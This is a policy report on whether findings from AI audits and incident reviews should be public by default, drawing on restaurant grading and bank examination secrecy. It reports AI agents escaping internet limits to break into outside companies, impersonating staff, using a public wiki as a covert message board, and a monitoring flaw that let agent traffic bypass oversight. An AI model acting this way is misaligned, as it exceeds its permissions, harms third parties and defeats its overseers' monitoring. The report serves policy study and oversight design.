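# Should findings from AI system inspections and incident reviews be public by default?

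## Inspection findings, incident reviews and the meaning of a public default

Public authorities inspect restaurants, meat plants, banks and nuclear power stations, but the rules on how much of their findings the public may see vary widely. In New York, passers-by can read a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window, whereas it is illegal for a bank to tell its customers how federal examiners rated it.

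People who examine artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decision. Outsiders have started to test the most capable AI systems, inspect the companies that build them and investigate when something goes wrong. They mostly work under one-off contracts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of their work.

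There are roughly three views about what should replace current practice. Some people want findings published unless somebody shows a reason to withhold them, and others want them confidential unless somebody shows a reason to release them. The third view, graded publication, calls for rules set in advance that determine whether a finding is published in full, redacted, delayed, summarised or pooled with those of other firms. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts, such as whether publicity makes firms safer or only makes them less open about their problems. Other industries have decades of experience with these factual questions.

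### The terms

In an inspection, a public authority examines a system or a company against a standard; an examination by a private body is called an audit. The closest AI equivalent to an inspection is the testing of models before release by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, the testers found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

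In one audit, in March 2026, an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The evaluator attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of visit an embedded assessment because the outsiders get access like an employee's.

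The phrase "against a standard" fits AI poorly at present. A food inspector works from a health code, but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced an accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing the most advanced AI. An AI finding therefore tends to be several pages of argument, and reducing it to a letter grade would lose most of what makes it useful.

An incident report is a notice, usually from the company involved, that something harmful or dangerous has happened. An incident review comes later and examines what happened, why, and what should change. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got round the limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in was an incident report. The incident review followed in July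 and August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. If the models had reached the open internet and stopped there, harming no one, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### A grade in the window, a rating under seal

New York has required restaurants to post letter grades since July 2010. Inspectors arrive unannounced and add up points for violations. The New York City Health Department's *How We Score and Grade* assigns at least 7 points for food at an unsafe temperature, at least 5 for unwashed salad, and at least 2 for badly sanitised utensils. A total of 13 or less earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. The department's *Requirements for Posting Letter Grade Cards* requires the card to be within five feet of the entrance and four to six feet off the ground.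 Owners who fail to post it risk a fine of up to $1,000.

Bank examiners also grade each US bank from 1 (best) to 5. The grade is called a CAMELS rating, after the six things examiners assess: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The system covers more than 8,500 institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Each bank learns its own rating but must keep it confidential.

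In 2005, US bank regulators learned that insurers had been asking banks for their supervisory ratings before selling liability cover for directors and officers. The four federal agencies that then supervised banks and savings associations (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS) responded with the *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005). The advisory says that, except in very limited circumstances, banks are "prohibited by law from disclosing their CAMELS rating" to outsiders. The examination report belongs to the agency, even when it is in the bank's files. Banks were to refer insurers to their quarterly financial reports and any public enforcement orders instead.

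The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives two reasons for this secrecy in a proposed rule of August 2026. Examiners and bankers need to speak candidly to each other, and bad news about a bank can drive away customers and investors and start a run. The second reason seems to explain most of the contrast with restaurants. A diner who sees a C eats elsewhere, and the restaurant loses one sale, but depositors who see a 4 may all withdraw their money in the same week and cause the failure of a bank that might have recovered if its rating had stayed private.

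Still, the OCC (2026) also concludes that its present rules put too much weight on confidentiality and make it harder for the public to hold the agency to account. Its modest remedy would let banks share findings without prior approval in six situations, for instance with a merger partner who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) that the proposal would also permit the release of supervisory information at least 25 years old. Comments closed on October 5, 2026. Two months later the FFIEC (2026), the council that coordinates bank examination among the federal agencies, announced a revision of CAMELS that it said would make ratings more transparent, meaning that the factors behind each rating would be clearer.

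### What a default decides

Under a public default, findings are published unless someone shows a stated reason to withhold them. Whoever wants findings withheld therefore has to argue for an exception.

The Federal Reserve applies both a public default and a confidential default under one regulation, *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020). The Board may withhold parts of an ordinary record only if the law forbids their release or it reasonably foresees that releasing them would harm a protected interest. It must separate out and release the rest. Someone who requests a supervisory finding, however, must show a "substantial need" for it that outweighs the need for confidentiality. Even if officials weigh the same kinds of harm in both cases, a weak argument for secrecy is enough to withhold a supervisory finding but not an ordinary record.

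The default also determines what happens when nobody acts. A company that supplied information to the Board has up to ten working days to object to its release, and if it misses the deadline, the Board treats it as having no objection. New York does much the same with restaurant grades. A restaurant facing a B or a C may post a "grade pending" card until its hearing, but an owner who ignores the notice and misses the hearing must post the inspector's grade. A bank's rating, by contrast, stays secret if nobody acts.

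Even the more open half of the Federal Reserve's regulation falls short of a full public default, because the Board releases nothing until somebody asks. (Records that it has released and that people have requested three or more times go into its online reading room.) Asking is difficult when outsiders don't know what has been found. For example, METR's evaluator at Anthropic found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. Under a public default, Anthropic could argue for withholding that finding until the flaw was fixed. If findings were confidential by default, an outsider would have to argue for the release of one they had no way of knowing about.

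A public default does not require publishing everything. New York issues no grades to food carts, school and hospital cafeterias or soup kitchens. A confidential default can also allow some disclosure. Final enforcement orders against banks are public, and so is one section of the reports on how well banks serve their local communities. The label matters less than the rest of the rule, because a public default with loose grounds for exceptions could easily release less than a confidential one with an official who readily grants requests.

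### The choices inside a publication rule

Any such rule must specify how much detail is published. Charnock and colleagues list four options for AI: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They favour detailed reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues would vary the detail by reader. The company's board and senior executives would get everything, other staff and relevant government bodies a lightly redacted version, and the public a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence the auditor's access justifies.

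Whether to name the firm depends on the purpose of publishing the findings. Diners can't use a hygiene grade without the restaurant's name, but readers who only want to learn which faults are common don't need names. The Federal Reserve allows some confidential data to be released in aggregate, provided nobody can work out a single company's figures. That suits 8,500 banks, but there are so few companies at the AI frontier that a knowledgeable reader could often guess which one a finding came from.

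Delaying publication can matter more for AI findings than for restaurant grades. A New York restaurant that misses an A on the first visit gets no grade, and the inspector returns unannounced, typically within a month. Boston likewise posts a first grade only if it is an A, and an owner unhappy with the second result may pay for another inspection. In both cities, the public therefore often sees a grade for a kitchen whose owner has had a warning. That is defensible for kitchens, which do not change much in a month. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, so a similar delay can leave readers with a report on a system that no longer exists.

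The rule must also give someone the power to redact and state the grounds for doing so. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer see the report before publication and give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction is material to the conclusions. That disclosure seems worth requiring, since readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a server name or the main finding.

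A New York restaurant can appeal any of an inspector's observations to OATH, the city's administrative tribunal, and a win there can change the grade. At the Federal Reserve, people requesting documents can appeal too. A requester who is refused has 90 days to do so and can then go to court, while a company that objected to a release gets the Board's reasons and ten working days before the document goes out. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration over disputed redactions until a standard-setting body exists to handle them. If only firms can appeal, the rule will presumably come to favour them, because appeals will correct only the decisions that went against them.

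### How researchers isolate the effect of publication

The CDC, the US public health agency, reports that grade posting in New York was "associated with" better food safety practices in restaurants. Posting may not have caused the improvement, since practices may have been improving anyway, and better practices do not necessarily mean that fewer people got sick.

Suppose a city starts posting grades, and food-poisoning cases fall from 100 a month to 80. Before-and-after data alone would credit the grades with all 20. Now suppose that in similar cities without grades, the comparison group, cases fell from 100 to 90 over the same months. Something other than grading was evidently worth about 10, which leaves 10 for the grades. Researchers call this subtraction difference-in-differences. It rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly: that without grading, the city would have followed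 the same path as the others. If the city brought in grades after an unusually bad outbreak, its numbers were going to fall back whatever it did. (The argument over Los Angeles County's grade cards turns largely on a problem of this sort.)

A cutoff design compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary line in a rule. On a graded visit in New York, 13 points means an A and 14 means a B, and the difference may come down to how many fruit flies the inspector counted. Two such kitchens are close to identical, but one has a worse card in its window. If the B restaurants then improve more than the A restaurants just across the line, the card is a good candidate for the cause. The method fails when people can manipulate the score. An inspector who likes the owner may stop counting at 13, and the usual sign of this is an unusually large number of 13s in the data. Even when the method works,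 the result applies only to restaurants near the line and may not hold for filthy ones.

The two methods also measure different effects. Publicity can change the behaviour of the firm it names, which is specific deterrence, and of other firms that want to avoid being named, which is general deterrence. The cutoff comparison mostly misses general deterrence, since restaurants on both sides of the cutoff have the same reason to avoid a bad grade. A comparison between cities captures both effects but cannot separate them. Publication also usually comes with other incentives. In New York a low score also brings fewer inspections, and an A brings waived penalties, so some of any improvement may be due to the financial incentive.

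### The question

In this report, "findings" means the conclusions of inspections, audits and incident reviews, along with the reasoning and evidence behind them. Incident reports and near-miss notices are a harder case because they depend on a company's willingness to submit them. They matter here mainly because publishing reviews might reduce that willingness.

The systems in question are frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models and systems no more than about a year behind the best available. The AI statutes now in force each use their own definitions. Here, the term has to include models that a company uses only in-house, because the Hugging Face break-in began in internal testing. It excludes a hospital's scheduling software or a bank's loan-scoring model.

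Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish the summary, with the auditor attesting that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators themselves to publish. A strict public default follows the second approach. The body that made the finding, whether a public authority or a private auditor, publishes it and names the company, unless someone shows a reason the rule already recognises for withholding part of it.

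## The case for publishing by default

Supporters of a public default give four main reasons, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest. A firm takes more care when its reputation is at stake. People exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it. Publication lets outsiders check the inspector as well as the firm, and it lets other developers learn from one company's failure.

### The four reasons

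*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 auditors, researchers and advocates, and 89% agreed that companies take no action on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. An internal audit lead at a technology company told the researchers that the best way to get an issue dealt with was "to have the press report on it". Private advice is easier to ignore, and 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that companies did not make. However, the survey is evidence of what respondents believe, and only 56 of them had ever taken part in an audit.

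A default would also make publicity certain. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs set AI agents an impossible task, and the agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts of the episode, though no regulator required it. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that knowing the other would publish disciplined each organisation, but concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open. When a company's agents misbehave on its own servers, there is no second party to publish an account, so a rule would be needed to make publication certain.

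One argument for publishing is that people are entitled to know about risks others impose on them, whether or not publicity improves anyone's behaviour. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but was harmed by it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that when an industry can seriously harm others, the government and the public have an interest in hearing about high-risk events. Nobody can opt out of being hacked by another company's model, but people who know about the risk can take precautions, claim damages or vote for stricter rules. The argument is strongest for the people affected, and a prompt private warning would give them much of what they are owed. It supports telling everyone only if everyone is exposed, which is plausible for a system that can break into computers anywhere.

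Inspectors need checking too. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, raised this concern about METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in. He said that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion and that evaluators want to stay on good terms with a company so they can keep working. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedent in other industries for auditors being compromised because the audited firm selects or pays them.

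Two audits of hiring software show how publication helps outsiders judge an audit. The company pymetrics let its auditors present their full methods and results at an academic conference. Other researchers then published an open letter objecting that pymetrics had marketed the work as a "third-party audit" even though it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, required readers of its audit report to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and readers who had not signed could not easily judge who was right. A secret audit may even do harm if people know it happened. Charnock and colleagues warn that people may gain a false sense of security if they take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate.

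When one company discloses an incident, others can learn what to look for in their own records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a collection of reports could also show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

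Developers could share such lessons privately, but Arnold and Llerena reply that useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in came from academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies, and that most of the relevant experts work outside government. Whoever ran a closed channel would have to choose the experts beforehand. Their argument seems right for a new kind of failure, when nobody yet knows whose expertise matters, but it is less persuasive for a familiar one.

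### Why supporters distrust voluntary disclosure

As of September 2026, US law placed no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour to the public, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Companies still disclose some of this behaviour. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI set out a voluntary disclosure process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

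Supporters object that companies still choose whether to publish. In an early example from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had happened. Outsiders can't easily fill such gaps. FAS, a US science policy group, notes that the main public databases of AI incidents rely on media stories, which probably cover a small fraction of incidents.

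Candour can also hurt a company's business. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that don't. Company lawyers have their own reasons for caution, since an honest account of what went wrong is, according to the AI Incident Database, what a plaintiff's attorney would like to find.

### The unraveling argument

Economists have a well-known argument, called unraveling, that a legal duty to disclose might be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how voluntary disclosure can lead to full disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes the argument.

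Suppose that firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that every firm scores the average, 50. Every firm above 50 will therefore publish. The firms still silent now range from 0 to 50, so outsiders assume that they score 25, and every firm above 25 publishes too. The average for silent firms halves with each round, and after seven rounds it is below 0.4. In the end, only the firm with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

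If this worked in practice, a public default would add little. But it needs several conditions:

- Outsiders must know that the firm has a score, and they must think the worse of it for staying silent.
- The firm must be able to prove its score, and outsiders must be able to understand the proof.
- Publishing must cost nothing. If it costs the equivalent of 10 points, in legal risk for example, every firm below 20 stays silent. Outsiders credit silent firms with 10, and a firm that scores 20 would also be left with 10 after paying to publish.
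- The firm must know what its audience wants to hear, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog post adds.
- Publishing must not set off a price war. *Strategic information disclosure* (2011) shows that even a high-quality firm may keep quiet if better-informed customers would shop around more and drive down prices.

Most of these hold less well for AI. There is no agreed scale for safety, so a company can choose what to measure. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) warns that companies can choose what to include in their voluntary model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits.

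For incidents, the most important condition is that outsiders know the firm has something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers withhold information, even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings, because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

In an example with 200 firms, half have been inspected and know their scores, which are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other half haven't been inspected, so they have nothing to publish, and their true average is 50. Outsiders can't tell which silent firms have been inspected. The 50 inspected firms that score above 50 publish first. The 150 silent firms then average about 41.7, because 100 of them average 50 and the other 50 average 25. Inspected firms that score between about 42 and 50 publish next, and the process stops when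 the average reaches about 41.4. About 41 firms with poor scores never publish, because outsiders mistake them for firms with nothing to report.

In general, if a share *p* of firms hold a finding, the cutoff *t* below which they stay silent satisfies

*p* × *t*² / 200 = (1 − *p*) × (50 − *t*).

If 90% of firms hold a finding, those with findings below about 24 stay silent. If 10% do, the cutoff rises to about 49, and nearly every firm with below-average news can hide it. In a related model from Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to find out whether a firm has any information.

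An unreported AI incident fits this model well. Before Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, the company's silence looked the same as that of a developer with nothing to report. Companies can also add to the uncertainty by not looking for problems. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many corporate legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. A duty to publish findings would give companies more reason not to look unless the law also required them to, which may be why most supporters ask for both.

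The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger for incidents than for audits. If a law requires every frontier developer to have an audit each year, everyone knows that a finding exists, and a company that withholds it invites suspicion. Announcing that an audit took place might then be enough to push the better companies to publish. Incidents are not scheduled, so when a company says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no incident or chose not to disclose one.

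### What the advocates ask for

Few advocates ask for everything to be public by default. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require independent audits and the disclosure of "key components" of the results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, told them that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. A legal duty would bind every auditor's clients equally. In their survey, 82% of respondents favoured compulsory disclosure, with 42% wanting the full code, methods and outcomes released and 39% wanting only key metrics. Costanza-Chock and colleagues leave open whether the results should be public, like restaurant health inspections, or held in a database for vetted readers, like the airline industry's safety audits.

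Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, goes further on incidents, arguing that lawmakers should expand existing transparency laws so that the public learns of the next one, whichever company it comes from. He told Nolan in September 2026 that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the laws US states have passed so far would not cover the recent incidents. His proposal does not specify how much the public should be told about an incident.

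Other proposals put more weight on investigation than on publication. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, would extend compulsory reporting to near misses, require independent investigations of serious cases and ensure that developers share the lessons across the industry. It would also test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Freedman and Hadfield back the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety measures work. Arnold and Llerena value public scrutiny highly, but they stop short of publication by default and want wider reporting to government, which could then inform the public "where appropriate".

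After its encounter with Trajectory Labs' agents, Epoch AI proposed "full reporting" after tests as a minimum standard for evaluators. This is among the most demanding of these proposals, but it would apply only to evaluators, not to developers generally.

### The exceptions supporters accept

Nearly all advocates of publishing by default would withhold something. Costanza-Chock and colleagues accept that competitors or malicious actors could exploit a fully public audit. Arnold and Llerena would protect confidential business information and let companies pool or anonymise some reports. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, they would accept a brief notice first and the details later.

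*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a useful comparison with medicine. Drug companies keep synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and adverse event data. An AI company could similarly publish the evidence for a safety claim without revealing how to build the system. The paper also proposes letting researchers show sensitive material only to vetted experts, or register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk falls. Registration addresses Dye's problem because outsiders at least learn that there is something to ask about.

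### The facts the case depends on

The reputation argument depends on someone with power over the company reading the findings and acting on them. Diners may avoid a restaurant that does badly in an inspection, but an AI developer's customers may care more about price and performance than about a weakness in its internal monitoring. In that case, the pressure would have to come from investors, insurers, recruits and legislators. The threat to the company's reputation must also change its behaviour, not just the wording of reports.

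Publishing reports can keep inspectors in check only if they write as frankly for the public as they do in private. An inspector who expects publication to bring a fight over every sentence might soften the report, and readers would then be checking a less honest document.

Learning depends on a steady supply of reports. If companies respond to publication by looking less hard for problems or reporting fewer of them, other developers may learn less than they would have under a confidential system. The value of publishing also depends on whether editors can remove dangerous details and still leave enough for an outside expert to use.

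The entitlement argument could still hold even if the evidence on all of these points were unfavorable. But if publicity made companies more secretive and inspectors more timid, publication would have helped to increase the risks that the argument's supporters say people have a right to know about.

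## The case for confidentiality by default

Most people who defend confidentiality accept that inspectors should see nearly everything and that the government should hear about serious incidents. They object only to telling the public. They argue mainly that people say more to an inspector who will keep their answers confidential, so inspectors may learn less if their findings are published.

### Secret from whom?

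Bank supervision is the best-developed example. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, traces its secrecy to a time when examiners' work included checking that the cash was in the vault, and when a rumour could start a run. Examiners still feel strongly that they need candid conversations with a bank's managers and directors. Courts have developed a "bank examiner's privilege" that keeps reports from the public and plaintiffs' lawyers, although the regulator sees everything.

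The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a similar case for AI. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepts formal reporting to government for events that cross a defined threshold of seriousness. For near misses and other early warnings, it generally prefers voluntary sharing. It thinks such sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or helping a competitor. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to the government.

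This goes further than the bankers' argument, because it would keep some information from the regulator too. An engineer may well speak more freely to a peer at another company than to an official. But companies would then decide which near misses the government hears about, and GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reporting compulsory conflicts with this approach. California requires developers to report critical incidents to the state but exempts those reports from its public records law, so the government receives information that the public may not.

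### Candour between inspectors and firms

One of the OCC's two reasons for secrecy is the need for candour, which applies to both banks and examiners. If findings were public, banks would hesitate to share damaging information, and examiners would find it harder to give the blunt criticism that gets weaknesses fixed.

William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC when regulators created the bank rating system, argues against publishing the ratings in The Hill's *Why regulators’ confidential bank ratings should not be public information*. A rating involves a lot of judgement and may be wrong. If a published rating could also ruin a bank, examiners would face enormous pressure and would probably rate banks, especially large ones, better than they thought the banks deserved.

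Isaac says the regulators of his day knew that publication would put pressure on weak banks, and rejected it after much discussion. They had many weak banks to consider, since about 3,000 banks and thrifts failed in the 1980s. He adds that roughly half of the banks with the worst rating, 5, eventually recover, and that publication would leave them less time to do so. He speaks from experience running the system, but that experience doesn't show how many of those banks would have recovered even with publication.

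AI evaluators also depend on what staff will tell them. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to tell an onsite evaluator about concerns they have never raised with management. Others may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see. Employees may fear their managers more than the press. If so, keeping the report from the public would not help much, and the evaluator would also have to withhold their names from the company.

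### Attackers and competitors

The nearest AI equivalent to a bank run is an attack that exploits a published weakness before the company has fixed it. METR described the monitoring flaw it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Publishing the details before a fix would have given attackers that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns in its report on third-party assessments that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people get round them.

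Competitors could learn from an inspection too. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators inside a company may pick up how its engineers improve their agents' performance or approach security problems, even without being given documents about it. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, follow confidentiality agreements and protect assets such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

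Those are mostly reasons to control what information evaluators take away with them. The Forum's report does not argue against publishing an assessor's conclusions, and it lists comprehensive reporting of results as a feature of a good assessment. A reader can learn that a company's monitoring missed a tenth of its agents' activity without learning how to evade that monitoring. Software researchers who find a flaw usually tell the system's owner first but still publish the finding later.

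### Misreading and lawsuits

A published finding can also mislead people who don't know how the inspector reached it. One developer might give its auditor three months, while a rival allows only one week. If the first auditor finds twelve weaknesses and the second finds two, a newspaper that prints only the totals makes the more open company look six times worse. The Forum concedes that the lack of common standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

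Trade groups emphasized this gap in May and June 2026, when they opposed Illinois's SB 315, which would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that companies would risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet auditing standards that nobody had written. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the governor to have the state first study whether qualified auditors existed. A TechNet representative told legislators that the bill would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations", according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

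NetChoice and CCIA opposed the audits themselves and did not object to publishing the results, so they should not be counted as defenders of confidential audits. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the bill was aimed at, endorsed it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, responds to the trade groups' complaint about missing standards by arguing that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will itself encourage people to develop those standards. Until they do, the complaint is a fair reason to be wary of publishing a bare pass or fail.

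Isaac's compromise for banks is to publish any enforcement actions and the facts that led to a rating, but not the rating itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a public summary for AI that does almost the reverse, giving the conclusions but leaving out most of the detail. The danger in publishing bank findings comes from the rating, while for AI it more often comes from the technical detail.

Charnock and colleagues expect that AI developers may also be reluctant to give evaluators incident reports or board minutes because of the risk that a court will order their disclosure in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on the breach. But a confidential default would not remove this risk, because a court can order a company to produce documents it has never published. Developers would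 need a legal privilege like the one for bank examinations, and a victim such as Hugging Face would then have to prove its case from other evidence.

### When the company can refuse

AI developers can mostly choose whether to let evaluators in, unlike restaurants, which can't turn a health inspector away. If the findings will be public, a developer that agrees takes on legal and reputational risks it could avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could reduce both the number of companies willing to take part and the depth of access they allow.

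One proposed remedy is an exit clause that lets developers withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade nervous developers to take part, but it would also skew the public record toward assessments that went well.

Experience so far is mildly encouraging for publication. METR reported publicly on weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and the chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. However, both companies are under intense public scrutiny, so their willingness is weak evidence of how a developer that has never let anyone in would respond. The argument is also much weaker if the law makes inspection compulsory, because companies could not refuse, although they could still cooperate grudgingly.

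### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier developers have 100 incidents a year and report 80 of them in confidence. If each confidential report prevents an average of 0.5 repeats of the same failure, the system prevents 40 repeats. Now suppose that a public report prevents an average of 0.9 repeats, because every developer can learn from it. Then 45 public reports would prevent 40.5 repeats, so publication prevents more repeats as long as the number of reports doesn't fall from 80 to below 45.

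More generally, if each confidential report prevents *c* repeats and each public one prevents *p*, publication wins while the number of public reports is greater than

80 × *c* / *p*.

If public and confidential reports are equally useful, publication is the worse policy if it leads to even one fewer report. Small changes to the assumptions also greatly change how many reports can be lost before confidentiality becomes the better policy.

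| Change to the invented example | Repeats prevented in confidence | Public reports needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 45 |
| Developers share confidential reports with each other, so each prevents 0.7 repeats | 56 | 63 |
| Each public report helps attackers, doing as much harm as 0.2 repeats | 40 | 58 |
| Companies stop reporting their most instructive failures, so the average public report prevents 0.6 repeats | 40 | 67 |
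| Fear of publicity makes companies careful enough to avoid 10 incidents outright | 40 | 34 |

Sharing among developers matters most to the industry's case, because it could deliver much of the benefit of publication without making findings public. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards). The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but doesn't give the number of reports shared or faults fixed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how members use the agreement unclear.

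For AI, every number in the example is unknown. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it looked for them, so even the companies can't be sure how many incidents they have had. Without that total, nobody can work out what share they report. Nobody has measured how many repeats a report prevents either, or how many fewer incidents companies would report if the reports were public. Aviation and medicine offer better evidence on how publicity affects reporting. Banks have had confidential examinations for two centuries, yet CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) finds little research on the benefits and drawbacks of releasing more of what examiners learn.

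### Protection from deserved criticism

The main objection is that confidentiality protects bad firms and bad inspectors as well as frank ones. The OCC worries about information that could provoke a negative public reaction, but such a reaction is sometimes justified. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that publicly vouches for its monitoring system before evaluators find that the system missed unauthorised activity by AI agents. That finding would rightly embarrass the developer, and the narrow right of redaction that Charnock and colleagues propose would not cover it.

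Secrecy also tends to spread. Tahyar, a lawyer at Davis Polk, accepts that financial stability justifies some of it but thinks much of the rest shields regulators from accountability. For instance, regulators' guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies began as secret letters that banks could not show their clients. She also cites a study of 60 financial holding companies, which must be well capitalised and well managed to keep their full powers. Nearly all of them told investors they were well capitalised, but many did not disclose whether they were well managed. The Federal Reserve treats a failure to meet the management requirement as confidential.

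Some critics of confidential supervision would loosen it rather than abolish it. Brookings' *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* argues that regulators and Congress could relax the restrictions without greatly harming deliberations between banks and their supervisors. If so, the current rules keep far more information secret than candid discussion requires.

Defenders of confidentiality can answer that a company also escapes criticism when it hides a failure, and then nobody else learns from it. They think it is better for only the regulator to know than for nobody outside the company to know. This is persuasive only if companies reveal substantially more in confidence, including where the law already requires them to report. The security argument also requires that redaction and delay be inadequate to protect dangerous details. If they are adequate, it supports redacting or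 delaying reports rather than withholding them.

Above all, whoever receives the confidential findings must be willing and able to act on them. Bank regulators can order a bank to stop a risky practice. Isaac himself says regulators had every tool they needed before three large regional banks failed in 2023 but did not use them promptly. Evaluators working under contract inside an AI company can't order it to do anything. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to be able to take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body, but a board may have its own reasons not to fix a costly problem.

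## Graded publication and the AI laws that use it

Supporters of graded publication think both defaults treat very different kinds of information alike. An auditor's conclusion, the logs that support it and the exact command that switches off a company's monitoring are all "findings", but they interest different readers and could do different amounts of damage if misused. A graded rule sorts findings into kinds beforehand and gives each kind its own default.

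Graded publication can look much like a public default with exceptions, but it can keep whole categories of documents private even if nobody has shown that publishing any one document in them would hurt anyone. Other categories are published without anybody having to ask. This avoids many arguments over single documents and lets companies know in advance what they are agreeing to. But the most important decision comes when someone draws up the categories, usually before anyone has seen a finding.

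### Three ways to grade the same finding

Researchers published three detailed schemes for AI in 2026. A flaw METR discovered at Anthropic is a good test of them. Changing one setting let an agent's traffic bypass monitoring. Outsiders had reason to want to know about this, but the details would have helped an attacker until Anthropic fixed the flaw.

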